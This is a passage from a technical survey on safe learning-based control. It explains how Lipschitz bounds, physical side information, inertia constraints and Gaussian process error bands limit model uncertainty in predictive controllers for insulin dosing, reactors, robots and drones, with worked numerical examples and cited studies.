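At distance d from the nearest measurement, the envelope can be as wide as 2(w̄ + L · d). To keep it narrow everywhere, the learner needs a measurement close to every combination of inputs it might use, and the number required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If every input ranges from 0 to 1 and no point may differ from its nearest measurement by more than 0.1 in any input, one input takes 5 measurements, two take 25 and ten take almost 10 million. Xiong, He and Du (2025), in *Learning Economic Model Predictive Control via Clustering and Kernel-Based Lipschitz Regression*, name this exponential need for data, and the resulting computing time, as the main drawback of Lipschitz interpolation.

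The insulin controller in *CHoKI-based MPC for blood glucose regulation in Artificial Pancreas* (Sonzogni, Manzano and colleagues, 2024) predicts a diabetic patient's blood glucose five minutes ahead from 17 inputs, which are recent glucose readings, meals and insulin doses. Covering the space of possible inputs as densely as in the example would take about 760 billion measurements, but the controller had between 4,000 and 5,300 per patient. Successive glucose readings can't vary independently, so the patient's real states fill only a small part of that space. Even so, most predictions must rely on measurements some distance away.

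Planning several steps ahead makes the problem worse, because each prediction starts from an earlier one that may already be wrong. For one virtual patient, Sonzogni and colleagues assumed an error of about 10 milligrams per decilitre in the first prediction and a constant of 4.89 for past glucose values. Their formula gives a margin of about 50 for the second step and over 290 for the third, which is wider than the entire permitted range from 55 to 300. The controller for this patient therefore chooses doses freely for only two steps, or ten minutes, and follows a fixed rule for the rest of its one-hour plan.

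### Separate constants for inputs and outputs

A single L has to cover the most sensitive input, so it overstates the effect of all the others. Manzano Crespo, Munoz de la Pena and colleagues (2021), in *Componentwise Holder Inference for Robust Learning-Based MPC*, treat the effect of each input on each output separately. In the Lipschitz case, the bound for output i becomes

|f_i(z) − f_i(z′)| ≤ L_i1 · |z₁ − z′₁| + L_i2 · |z₂ − z′₂| + …,

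with one constant for each combination of output and input. The envelope works as before, with this sum in place of L times the distance. Milanese and Novara achieve something similar by rescaling the inputs, so that a unit step in any of them has a comparable effect.

The insulin controller uses separate Lipschitz constants for glucose, meals and insulin. For the first virtual patient, these were 0.74, 5.46 and 0.29, whereas a single constant would have been 3.46. A difference in insulin dose therefore widens the envelope about a twelfth as much as it would with the single constant, while a difference in meals widens it more.

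Sonzogni and colleagues tested the controller on eight virtual patients over three simulated days, with three meals a day. All eight met the medical targets for avoiding low blood sugar, which is the more immediate danger, but they spent less than the recommended 70 percent of the time in the normal range because their blood sugar was often too high. The main cause was an extra limit on insulin, which overestimated how much insulin from earlier doses was still active. In another test, where the patients' sensitivity to insulin varied during the day, one patient had three episodes of low blood sugar.

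The controller doesn't offer a strict worst-case guarantee. It assumes a first-step error that 90 percent of predictions stayed within, rather than the largest error observed, and it is allowed to exceed its glucose limits at a penalty when no plan satisfies them. The envelope's mathematics would support a strict guarantee, but the margins would have been even wider.

### Local constants

A function can also be steep in one region and flat in another. Suppose the response of the machine with the dial can change by at most 2 per unit up to setting 1.2, and by at most 0.5 per unit beyond it. From setting 1 to setting 2, the response can then rise by at most 2 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.8. This puts the upper limit at setting 2 at 1.35, so the engineer may run the test that a constant of 2 everywhere would have ruled out.

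Finding suitable regions can be difficult, so Milanese and Novara propose a simpler method. They fit a rough model first and apply the envelope only to the difference between the real function and the model. In the example, a rough model that predicts a response of half the dial setting matches both readings exactly. If the difference changes by at most 0.7 per unit, then at setting 2 it is at most 0.75 in either direction. The model predicts 1 there, so the response lies between 0.25 and 1.75. The upper limit is the same as before because the slope of the response can still be as high as 1.2, but the lower limit has risen from −0.75 to 0.25.

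Xiong and colleagues use an algorithm to sort the data into clusters and estimate a Lipschitz constant for each one. Predictions are faster because each uses the data of only one cluster, but they can jump where two clusters meet, so the controller needs a safety margin for these jumps. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses a global bound in its safety proof, while its running controller checks each component of the state with locally estimated constants. The local constants make the check less restrictive, but its reliability depends on how accurately they are estimated.

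### Exploring a chemical reactor

*Online learning robust MPC* (Manzano, Calliess and colleagues, 2020) uses the link between distance and error to limit exploration. Its predictive controller may plan only through inputs within a distance τ of some stored measurement. The prediction error is then at most L · τ + 2w̄, and the controller keeps a corresponding margin from its safety limits. As it moves, it stores new measurements, which expand the region where it may plan.

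Manzano and colleagues simulated a stirred tank in which a chemical reacts while a coolant controls the temperature. The controller sets the coolant temperature, between 300 and 400 kelvin, and must keep the concentration of the chemical below 0.88 moles per litre. Its data covered only temperatures from 335 to 370 kelvin. With all quantities scaled to a range from 0 to 1, the estimated Lipschitz constant L was 1.62, and the largest τ with which the controller could still plan was 0.10. They set τ to 60 percent of that value in case the estimate of L was too low. By their formula, the prediction error could then be about 0.14 on the same scale.

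The first target, a concentration of 0.14, was outside the region covered by the data, and the controller reached it gradually as it collected measurements. The second target, 0.93, was above the safety limit, so the controller settled at the closest concentration it could safely hold. According to Manzano and colleagues, the controller would not have reached its targets without the exploration rule, and without a limit on τ its predictions would have become too poor to keep the tank within its limits. Their proof assumes the estimated L equals the true one, but the estimate comes from differences between measurements, so it can be too low in regions the tank has never visited.

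### A cheaper alternative to Gaussian processes

A learner can apply the same reasoning to a controller's settings instead of the dynamics. Each experiment runs the controller with one choice of settings and measures its performance and its safety, for example the distance to an obstacle. If safety changes by at most L per unit change in the settings, a safe experiment also shows that nearby settings are safe. SafeOpt, a widely used method of this kind, estimates performance and safety with Gaussian processes. In a standard implementation, the computing time for these models grows with the cube of the number of experiments.

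CoLSafe, the method in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025), replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of all measurements within a distance λ. The time to compute this average grows only in proportion to the number of experiments, or more slowly with some preparation. The average can be off by up to L · λ because it uses measurements from up to λ away, plus an error from noise that shrinks as more measurements enter the average. The method doesn't need a hard noise bound, but its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. An earlier version, in *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2023), guaranteed safety. The 2025 version also guarantees that the final settings come close to the best ones the learner can safely reach.

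In simulation, both methods tuned two settings of a seven-joint robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. After about 400 experiments, SafeOpt took around an hour on a laptop to choose the next one, while CoLSafe took 12.3 seconds. CoLSafe also expanded its set of safe settings faster at first, but it stopped after about 60 experiments, while SafeOpt went on to find a larger set. Baumann and colleagues attribute the smaller set to CoLSafe's more conservative error bounds. With their values of L = 1.75 and λ = 0.5, the first part of the error bound is 0.875, and more experiments do not reduce it. A smaller λ would, but fewer measurements would then go into each average.

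Baumann and colleagues also tuned three settings on a real robot arm, starting from the manufacturer's controller. CoLSafe caused no failures and improved performance faster than SafeOpt. Baumann and colleagues caution that the difference in exploration speed depends on how both methods are tuned and is hard to generalise. They recommend SafeOpt if computing time is no concern and the learner needs the largest possible safe set. They recommend CoLSafe for small onboard computers and problems with many settings.

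## Building physical laws and limits into the model

A Lipschitz constant limits the size of a change but not its direction. For the machine with the dial, the readings at settings 0 and 1 and a constant of L = 1.2 left a range of −0.75 to 1.75 at setting 2. If the engineer also knows that turning the dial up never lowers the response, the response at setting 2 must be at least 0.45, the lowest possible response at setting 1. At setting 0.5, the range shrinks at both ends, from −0.15 to 0.65 down to −0.05 to 0.55. The upper limit at setting 2 stays at 1.75 because the response could still rise steeply.

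In *Learning Dynamical Systems with Side Information*, Ahmadi and El Khadir (2020) define side information as any knowledge of the dynamics other than recorded trajectories. They represent each piece as a set of functions that contains the true dynamics. A candidate model must belong to all of these sets as well as fit the data.

| What the engineer knows | Example | Candidates that leave the model set |
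|---|---|---|
| A limit on rates of change | A car can't gain more than 10 metres per second each second | Models that predict faster acceleration |
| Monotonicity | More thrust never reduces a drone's upward acceleration | Models in which it does so anywhere |
| Independence | A wheeled robot moves the same way everywhere on a flat floor | Models whose predictions vary with position |
| Part of the equations | Height changes at a rate equal to vertical speed | Models with any other rate |
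| A region the state can't leave | The infected share of a population stays between 0 and 1 | Models that lead out of the region |
| A conserved quantity | A pendulum without friction keeps its energy | Models in which the energy grows or fades |
| An impossible motion | A wheel can't roll sideways | Models that predict a sideways velocity |

Independence is especially valuable because it makes distant measurements relevant. If only the heading of a wheeled robot affects how it moves, a measurement in one corner of a room is also valid in the others. At five measurements per input, as in the earlier example, covering the heading alone takes 5 measurements instead of the 125 needed to cover two position coordinates and the heading.

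### Intersecting intervals

Djeumou, Vinod and colleagues (2020), in *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems*, designed two algorithms for a machine whose behaviour has suddenly changed, so that the only useful data come from the last moments of its current run. They write the dynamics in continuous time as

ẋ = f(x) + G(x)u,

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f is the part that doesn't depend on the action, and G is the effect of the action. Both f and G are unknown, but the engineer supplies a Lipschitz constant for each of their entries and a noise bound.

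The first algorithm, DaTaReach, computes a reachable set in the form of a box that must contain the state at each future time. It works as follows:

1. At each recorded state, find the ranges of f and G that the Lipschitz constants and the other records allow.
2. Remove the values that could not have produced the measured rate of change. Suppose f lies between −1 and 1, G lies between 0 and 3, and action 2 gave a rate of exactly 5. Then 2G = 5 − f, so G must be at least 2.
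3. Go through the records again until no range shrinks any further, since a narrower range at one state also tightens the ranges at its neighbours.
4. For the states in the current box, intersect the ranges that all the records allow, and then intersect the result with the side information. If the engineer knows that f is zero, G in the example must be exactly 2.5.
5. Find a larger box that the state can't leave during the next time step.
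6. Compute the box at the end of the step and start again from there.

For a constant action u and a time step Δt, the computation in the last step is

R_next = R + (f(R) + G(R)u) · Δt + (J_f + J_G u)(f(S) + G(S)u) · Δt²/2.

Here R is the current box, S is the larger box from step 5, f and G now stand for ranges, and J_f and J_G are the ranges of their derivatives. If only the Lipschitz constants are known, each derivative can be anything from −L to L. Monotonicity narrows this range to between 0 and L, and independence from a variable makes the derivative with respect to it zero. Step 5 needs short time steps because the possible changes can keep enlarging one another without limit over a long one. Djeumou and colleagues derive a step length that is always short enough.

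In a simulation, the DaTaReach algorithm used data from 1.5 seconds of random driving to predict where a unicycle, a single wheel controlled by its speed and turning rate, could be over nearly four more seconds. The predicted region shrank when the model included the fact that the wheel's position doesn't affect its motion. It shrank again when the model also included the facts that the wheel stands still without a command and turns at exactly the commanded rate.

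The second algorithm, DaTaControl, uses the reachable set to choose actions, looking only one step ahead. One version picks the action with the best possible outcome in the reachable set, and the other picks the action that works best for a single trajectory inside it. Djeumou and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the chosen action can be than the best one, and this limit falls as the reachable set gets smaller. Neither version plans for the worst case, and DaTaControl doesn't guarantee safety as it stands. They note that a pessimistic version could be written as a semidefinite program.

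In the control experiments, also simulated, DaTaControl started with ten random samples of each machine's motion. The unicycle had to drive to a fixed point. A quadrotor had to reach a set horizontal speed in one test and a set height in another. A Boeing 747 with a damaged tail had to reach a set pitch angle. For the quadrotor and the aircraft, ten samples cover about a tenth of a second of flight. The side information consisted of basic facts, such as that velocity is the rate of change of position and that the aircraft's altitude doesn't affect its other movements.

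DaTaControl reached the target in all these tests. A method that uses Gaussian processes and another that searches for a short formula failed to bring the quadrotor to its set speed. Djeumou and colleagues report that DaTaControl ran three to five orders of magnitude faster than the competing methods and needed at most a third as many steps. Its speed advantage was smaller on a linear version of the aircraft, where it ran about a hundred times faster than a predictive controller designed for linear systems. The competing methods could not use most of the side information, so the experiments don't show how much of DaTaControl's advantage came from that information and how much came from the algorithm.

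The first version of the method, in *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Smooth Systems from Limited Data* (Djeumou, Vinod and colleagues, 2020), required exact measurements and a "sufficiently small" time step, but gave no formula for how small the step had to be. The later version removed both restrictions.

### Constraining the fit

Ahmadi and El Khadir look for a single model instead of a range. They describe the dynamics with polynomials and choose the coefficients that best fit the data among those that satisfy the side information. Some conditions, such as symmetry or a state where nothing changes, are linear equations in the coefficients. Conditions with an inequality are harder because they must hold at infinitely many points. For example, if infections can't push the infected share of a population below zero, a certain polynomial p(x) must be at least zero for every x between 0 and 1.

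Their solution is to look for a formula that makes the condition obvious. Any polynomial of the form

p(x) = x · s₀(x) + (1 − x) · s₁(x),

where s₀ and s₁ are sums of squares of other polynomials, is at least zero between 0 and 1, since x, 1 − x and all squares are. The polynomial x(1 − x), for example, equals x · (1 − x)² + (1 − x) · x². A computer can search for s₀, s₁ and the coefficients of p at the same time by solving a semidefinite program. The result holds at every point of the interval, including those far from any measurement. For problems with more variables, a suitable formula of limited degree may not exist even for a polynomial that meets the condition, so the search can miss some acceptable models.

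In Ahmadi and El Khadir's epidemic example, the true dynamics are a standard model of a sexually transmitted disease in men and women. The learner is given 20 slightly noisy snapshots of one outbreak and fits polynomials of degree three. Without side information, the fitted model reproduces the observed outbreak but is badly wrong for other infection levels. Ahmadi and El Khadir then add three facts as side information: nobody becomes infected if nobody is infected, infected shares stay between 0 and 1, and more infections in one sex never slow the spread to the other.

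They then used each fitted model to plan testing for a new outbreak in which 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women were infected at the start. Each plan weighed infections against the cost of tests, and they applied it to the true dynamics.

| Knowledge used in the fit | Men infected at the end | Women infected at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 45% | 40% |
| No spread without infections | 41% | 29% |
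| Also, shares stay between 0 and 1 | 31% | 12% |
| Also, infections in one sex never slow the spread to the other | 1% | 1% |
| True dynamics | 0% | 0% |

The first four rows used the same data. All 20 snapshots lie on one curve, so they barely constrain the model's behaviour away from it. The three facts provide much of the missing constraint.

A conserved quantity can strongly limit the candidate models. For example, if a pendulum's unknown angular acceleration is modelled as a polynomial of degree five in the angle and the speed, the polynomial has 21 coefficients. If the pendulum conserves energy, the acceleration must be the slope of a potential energy that depends only on the angle, so all terms with the speed disappear and six coefficients remain. The pendulum also swings the same way to the left as to the right, which leaves only the three odd powers of the angle. Ahmadi and El Khadir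 added the constraint that gravity always pulls the pendulum towards its lowest point. With ten noisy samples, they obtained a model almost identical to the true dynamics, whereas the unconstrained fit could not even reproduce the motions it had been fitted to.

More knowledge doesn't always improve a single best fit, however. Ahmadi and El Khadir also fitted the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations, to 20 snapshots of one trajectory. The average error over a large region was 1,470 without side information and 516 when the fit included a known resting point. Adding a condition on the direction of change raised the error to 664, and a further condition lowered it to 54.9. The true dynamics satisfy all of these conditions, but the fit selects the remaining candidate closest to the data, which can be further from the true dynamics than the previous choice. Adding a correct condition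 can't raise the worst error over a whole model set, because it only removes candidates.

### Projecting predictions

An engineer may already have a learned model that violates a known law. One remedy is to leave the model as it is and move each prediction to the nearest one that obeys the law. For a wheeled robot at position (p_x, p_y) with heading θ, the law against rolling sideways is

−ṗ_x · sin θ + ṗ_y · cos θ = 0.

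Suppose the robot faces along the x-axis and the model predicts a velocity of (1.0, 0.2), while the true velocity is (0.9, 0). Projection removes the sideways part and leaves (1.0, 0), which reduces the error from 0.22 to 0.1. If the law holds exactly, projection cannot increase the error of a predicted velocity in a known state. This guarantee does not extend to predictions over several steps, because an error in the predicted heading changes which direction counts as sideways.

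In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Learned Dynamics by Learning Pseudometrics and Constraint Manifolds*, Lin, Chou and Berenson (2024) also estimate the law from data. They first learn a model with Gaussian processes, use it to predict the velocities that many actions would produce in the same state, and look for directions in which none of these velocities point. They then train a second model to predict these forbidden directions from the state. They also identify and drop inputs that don't affect the motion, such as the robot's position.

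They tested it on a real robot with two driven wheels. The table gives the error summed over 40 predicted steps, at positions and headings away from the training data.

| Model | Without projection | With the learned law | With the textbook law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 1.33 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Position dropped | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Dropping the position helped more than projection did, and after that, the further gain from projection was small compared with the variation between tests. Near the training data, projection made no difference. With the most added noise, the learned law did slightly better than the textbook one (1.33 against 1.38, with position dropped). Lin and colleagues point out that a real robot doesn't follow the textbook law exactly.

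A law that the learner has estimated from data is useful for prediction, but only a law that the engineer can justify independently of the data can rule out candidate models with certainty. If a direction never appears in the learned model's predictions, it may be impossible, or the data may contain no example of it.

### Mass and inertia

The clearest physical limits apply to rigid bodies. Ten numbers describe how a rigid part of a robot responds to forces: its mass, three numbers for its centre of mass, and six for its rotational inertia, which is its resistance to changes in rotation. Seen along three suitable perpendicular axes through the centre of mass, the six numbers reduce to three principal moments of inertia:

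J₁ = Σ m(y² + z²), J₂ = Σ m(x² + z²), J₃ = Σ m(x² + y²).

The sums run over all the small pieces of mass m in the body. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives

J₁ + J₂ − J₃ = 2 · Σ m z²,

which can't be negative because no piece has negative mass. No principal moment can therefore exceed the sum of the other two, just as no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two together. A flat disc reaches the limit, with moments in the ratio (1, 1, 2). Moments of (1, 1, 3) are impossible, since Σ m z² would have to be −0.5.

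Older methods often required only a positive mass and positive moments, and (1, 1, 3) passes that test. A robot with such a part would even have positive kinetic energy in every motion, so its equations would look normal. Wensing, Kim and Slotine (2017), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities for Physically-Consistent Inertial Parameter Identification*, found a form of the full condition that computers can handle efficiently. They replace the moments with the spread of the mass along each axis, which works like a variance in statistics. For moments of (1, 1, 3) the spreads are 1.5, 1.5 and −0.5, and the negative value exposes the problem. More generally, the 4 × 4 matrix

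P = [ Σ, h ; hᵀ, m ]

must be positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive. Here Σ is the 3 × 3 matrix of spreads around the part's coordinate origin, h is the mass times the position of its centre, and m is the total mass. Later papers call P the pseudo-inertia matrix.

Every entry of P is a linear function of the ten parameters. The robot's equations of motion are also linear in them, so a semidefinite program finds the best physically possible fit without getting stuck at a worse one. Wensing and colleagues used this method to identify a leg of the Cheetah 3, a four-legged robot built at MIT. They also derived a similar condition for cases where an engineer knows that all the mass lies within a certain ellipsoid, such as one drawn around the part's casing.

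The linear form also suits set-membership estimation. Each force measurement confines the parameters to a strip, and the matrix condition removes the physically impossible part of the strips' overlap. If J₁ and J₂ are both 1 and the measurements allow any J₃ from 1.5 to 3, the requirement that J₃ not exceed J₁ + J₂ lowers the upper limit to 2 without another experiment.

A robot that picks up an unknown load has to update these numbers while it moves. Recent methods often use coordinates in which every possible value describes a physically possible body. *PRIME* (2026), a method for estimating the motion and inertia of legged robots together, uses log-Cholesky coordinates. These define a triangular matrix whose diagonal entries are exponentials and therefore positive, so the matrix times its own transpose is always positive definite. An optimiser can then vary all ten coordinates without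 checking a constraint. *System Identification under Constraints and Disturbance* (2026) achieves the same with coordinates for the mass and the spreads. *Desired Impedance Allocation for Robotic Systems* (2025) instead uses a measure of distance between the estimated and true matrix P that becomes infinite at the edge of the physically possible set, which keeps the estimate from crossing it.

The same coordinates can also produce varied training examples. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) randomly changes the triangular matrix to create many simulated robot bodies, all physically possible.

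Some methods don't impose these limits. The controller in *Predictive Control with Indirect Adaptive Laws for Payload Transportation by Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) estimates a vector of 65 numbers, although ten inertial parameters determine all of them. The larger vector makes the equations linear, but the updates don't keep the numbers consistent with each other or with any real body. The paper notes that projecting each update onto the set of physically possible values would fix this.

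A physically possible estimate can still be wrong. Ren, Zhu and Xiong (2026), in *LOAD*, trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot to walk along narrow beams with unknown loads on its back. A neural network estimates from the robot's recent movements how the load has changed the ten log-Cholesky coordinates of its torso, and the walking controller uses this estimate. The coordinates ensure that each estimate describes a physically possible body, but not that it matches the loaded robot. The simulated training loads went up to 8 kilograms. The real robot crossed a beam 10 centimetres wide with 6 kilograms on one side, and a beam 15 centimetres wide with 9 kilograms on one side or 11 evenly spread. However, tests with loads heavier than those in training exposed errors in both the inertia estimates and the walking controller.

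### Neural networks with a limited slope

The steepness of a neural network depends on all its layers together, so limiting it requires a separate method. A network alternates between multiplying its inputs by a matrix of weights and applying a simple function, such as setting negative numbers to zero. That function has a slope of at most 1. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch its input, so the product of these norms over all layers is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. Spectral normalisation divides each matrix by its norm, or by a multiple of it, to keep the product within a chosen limit.

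The Neural Lander, a drone controller that researchers at the California Institute of Technology presented in 2019, used this technique to learn the ground effect. The learned force depends on the thrust, but the controller needs the force to choose the thrust. It therefore alternates between the two calculations, which converge only if the network's output doesn't change too sharply with its input. The proof that the controller tracks its path relies on the same limit.

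Spectral normalisation can make a network much flatter than necessary. For example, a network with two inputs might have a first layer that multiplies them by 2 and 0.5, and a second that multiplies the results by 0.5 and 2. The network never has a slope above 1, but the product of the layers' norms is 4. Dividing each layer by its norm leaves a slope of only 0.25, although the limit allows 1. Newer designs can stay closer to the permitted slope. Some use weight matrices that preserve all lengths, so no direction shrinks. Others place a single matrix inequality on all layers and choose the weights through coordinates that always satisfy it, much like the log-Cholesky coordinates for inertia.

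The prediction error also depends on the real machine's Lipschitz constant, L. If the network's constant is K, the error can grow by up to L + K per unit of distance from a measurement. With L = K = 2, an error of 0.1 at a measurement could become 0.5 at a distance of 0.1.

### Hard constraints and penalties

All the methods so far impose hard constraints, which a model must satisfy exactly. Many neural networks learn physical laws through soft constraints instead. Training minimises the sum of the ordinary error and a penalty for predictions that break the law.

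Suppose noisy data suggest J₃ = 3 for a body whose other moments are both 1. A hard constraint gives the closest possible value, 2. With a penalty of weight λ, training minimises

(J₃ − 3)² + λ · (J₃ − 2)² for values above 2,

and arrives at J₃ = (3 + 2λ)/(1 + λ). Even with λ = 9 the answer is 2.1, which no real body can have. A larger weight brings it closer to 2 but never all the way.

A penalty also applies only at the points where the law is checked during training. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and training checks it at 0, 0.5 and 1. The function 100 · x(x − 0.5)(x − 1) is zero at all three points, so it incurs no penalty, but at 0.75 it is −4.7. Checking more points makes the gaps between them smaller but doesn't remove them. The sum-of-squares formulas of Ahmadi and El Khadir avoid this problem because they enforce the law at every point of the region.

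Soft constraints are easier to add to an existing training program than hard ones, and they can be the better choice when a law holds only approximately, because enough data can override them. But a soft constraint only penalizes candidate models that violate the law. It doesn't remove any from the model set, so a pessimistic planner still has to guard against them all.

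## Probabilistic models and the requirement that the dynamics stay the same

Much like a soft constraint, a Gaussian process discourages unrealistic functions by rating smooth functions as likely and jagged ones as unlikely, but it excludes none of them. A pessimistic planner needs a firm boundary, so engineers use the Gaussian process to construct an error band that contains the true dynamics with a chosen probability. The band still includes many functions that no real machine could follow, and the usual way of planning with it allows the dynamics to change during a plan.

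### From measurements to an error band

A Gaussian process relies on a kernel, a function k(z, z′) that measures how much the output at one input reveals about the output at another. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2ℓ²)),

which equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale ℓ determines how quickly it falls. Given a list y of measurements, the estimate μ and the standard deviation σ at any input z are

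μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ y,

σ(z)² = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ k(z).

Here K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of tested inputs, k(z) is the list of kernel values between z and each tested input, λ is the standard deviation of the noise, and I is the identity matrix. The measured values y appear only in the first formula, so the standard deviation depends on which inputs the learner tested but not on the values it measured.

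We return to the machine with the dial, which gave readings of 0 at setting 0 and 0.5 at setting 1. We set the length scale to 1 and λ to 0.05.

| Setting | Estimate μ | Standard deviation σ | Band μ ± 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.18 | −0.08 to 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.74 | −1.07 to 1.89 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 to 2.00 |

The band is narrow at a tested setting and widens with distance from it, as the Lipschitz envelope does. At setting 2 it reaches 1.89, so a planner with a limit of 1.8 would reject the test.

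### What the norm bound adds

Two standard deviations give a 95 percent range at each input if the true function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. A particular machine's dynamics are not a random draw, and a 95 percent chance at each input separately is not a 95 percent chance at all inputs together. Safety proofs therefore use a different assumption, the RKHS norm bound. RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a set of functions that are weighted sums of kernels:

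g(z) = α₁ k(z, z₁) + α₂ k(z, z₂) + …, with ‖g‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

The norm ‖g‖ measures the complexity of the function g, and the engineer assumes that this norm is at most B. With a length scale ℓ = 1, a function that is 0 at one setting and 1 at another has a norm of at least 1.26 if the settings are 1 apart, and at least 10 if they are 0.1 apart. A norm of at most B keeps the function's values between −B and B and gives it a Lipschitz constant of B/ℓ. It also limits how sharply the slope can change.

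The bound makes it possible to calculate a multiple β of the standard deviation that is large enough. Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, use a factor that, for noise no more spread out than a Gaussian with standard deviation λ, comes to

β = B + √( ln det(I + K/λ²) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function then lies between μ − βσ and μ + βσ at every input. The term B allows for the function's complexity, and the square root allows for noise. For the dial machine with B = 2 and δ = 0.05, β is 6.2, and the band at setting 2 runs from −4.2 to 5.0.

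Researchers often choose a smaller factor to avoid such wide bands. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) note that the theoretical value can be conservative and use 2 in their experiments. Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues (2024) use 2.5 in *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC*. These values make the controllers more useful, but the proofs no longer apply.

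Better formulas can also narrow the band. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, derive a tight band for noise with a hard limit. This band holds with certainty and has the same structure as the usual one. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares several bands in a simulated safe-control task. The controller had its lowest success rate with an older bound from a thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori. Bands of this kind still need a value for B, and *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) points out that engineers rarely have one.

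### Why the learner intersects successive bands

A new measurement can widen the band in some places. The dial machine's second reading raises β from 5.5 to 6.2 but hardly changes the estimate or the standard deviation at setting 5, which is far from the reading. The band there grows from ±5.5 to ±6.2. A response of 6, which the learner had ruled out, becomes possible again, and a plan that had passed the safety check may now fail it.

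The remedy is to keep only the functions that lie inside every band computed so far. This adds no risk, because the guarantee covers all the bands together.

Dubied and colleagues found that a predictive controller needs a further change because its plan follows the path that the estimate predicts. A new estimate may predict a different path, and the old plan may then fail the check. Their controller therefore keeps several Gaussian processes from different times and plans with a weighted mix of their estimates. The optimiser chooses the weights, so it can always return to an estimate that worked before.

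### Jagged functions inside the band

Prajapat and colleagues define the model set of their 2024 controller as all functions that stay within the band. This set includes many functions that the norm bound rules out. In the table above, a function could jump from −0.08 at setting 0.5 to 0.63 at setting 0.51 without leaving the band. Its slope would be about 70, whereas a norm of at most 2 limits the slope to 2. The wider theoretical band includes a response of 4 at setting 2, although a function with a norm of at most 2 never exceeds 2.

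The learner can discard the jagged functions by adding a Lipschitz bound. *Sample-Efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (Iten, Treven and colleagues, 2025) restricts its model set to functions that lie in the band and respect a known Lipschitz constant. A planner can still go wrong with this smaller set if it picks a different function at each step.

### A number that changes between steps

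Suppose a machine obeys

next state = state + a · action,

where a is fixed but unknown and lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The machine starts at 0, and the plan is to apply action +1 and then action −1. At the end of the plan, the state must lie within 0.3 of zero.

The action +1 moves the state to a, and the action −1 moves it back by the same amount. The machine ends at 0 whatever the value of a, so the plan is safe. However, a planner that computes one transition set after another rejects it. After the action +1, the planner records only that the state lies between 0.8 and 1.2. For the action −1, it again allows every value of a, so its range for the final state is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 to 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, which exceeds the limit of 0.3.

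The final state can be −0.4 only if a is 0.8 in one step and 1.2 in the next. No candidate in the model set behaves like this. The mistake also accumulates. After ten repetitions of the plan, the machine is still at 0, but the computed range is −4 to 4.

Probabilistic predictions can understate uncertainty when they treat the steps separately. Many methods redraw the unknown part of the dynamics at each step, as if it were noise, so high and low values partly cancel. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, give the example of a system that keeps 95 percent of its state at each step and adds an unknown constant. If the constant has a standard deviation of 1, it eventually contributes a standard deviation of 20 to the state. Redrawing it at every step reduces this to 3.2, which could make a dangerous plan look safe.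 Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, show that earlier work on predicting trajectories wrongly assumed this independence between steps.

A worst-case planner that treats the steps separately doesn't have this problem. It is too cautious but never unsafe, because its range always includes the case where the dynamics stay the same.

### Step-by-step propagation

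Koller and colleagues' controller, SafeMPC, works this way. It represents the possible states at each future time by an ellipsoid and computes the next ellipsoid as follows:

1. Approximate the engineer's rough model by a linear one at the centre of the current ellipsoid, and apply it to the whole ellipsoid.
2. Add the Gaussian process's error band at the centre.
3. Add a margin, based on Lipschitz constants, for states away from the centre.
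4. Enclose the result in a new ellipsoid.

A plan passes if every ellipsoid stays within the limits and the last one lies in a region where a backup controller is safe. If the optimiser finds no new plan at the next step, the machine follows the rest of the old one and then switches to the backup controller. Koller and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

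Each ellipsoid records where the machine might be, but not which function took it there. The planner therefore allows the dynamics to change at every step, which adds impossible states, and enclosing the results in ellipsoids adds more. Koller and colleagues limit the ellipsoids' growth by planning feedback rules instead of fixed actions. In the example above, if the second action is minus the measured state instead of −1, the final state lies within 0.24 of zero even when a changes, and the plan passes.

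Even with feedback, long plans did not work well in their pendulum simulation, where the controller had to explore without letting the pendulum fall over. The controller gathered the most information with four-step plans. With one-step plans it could barely leave its initial safe region, and with five-step plans the last ellipsoid was too large for effective exploration.

Dubied and colleagues report that box- and ball-shaped prediction regions often grow exponentially too, even for stable linear systems. Their method also works step by step, but it uses a distance measure under which feedback brings nearby trajectories closer together. This convergence shrinks the predicted region at a known rate, while new errors enlarge it. The method needs a suitable distance measure and feedback rule, and the computer may fail to find them for some nonlinear systems.

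### Sampling whole functions

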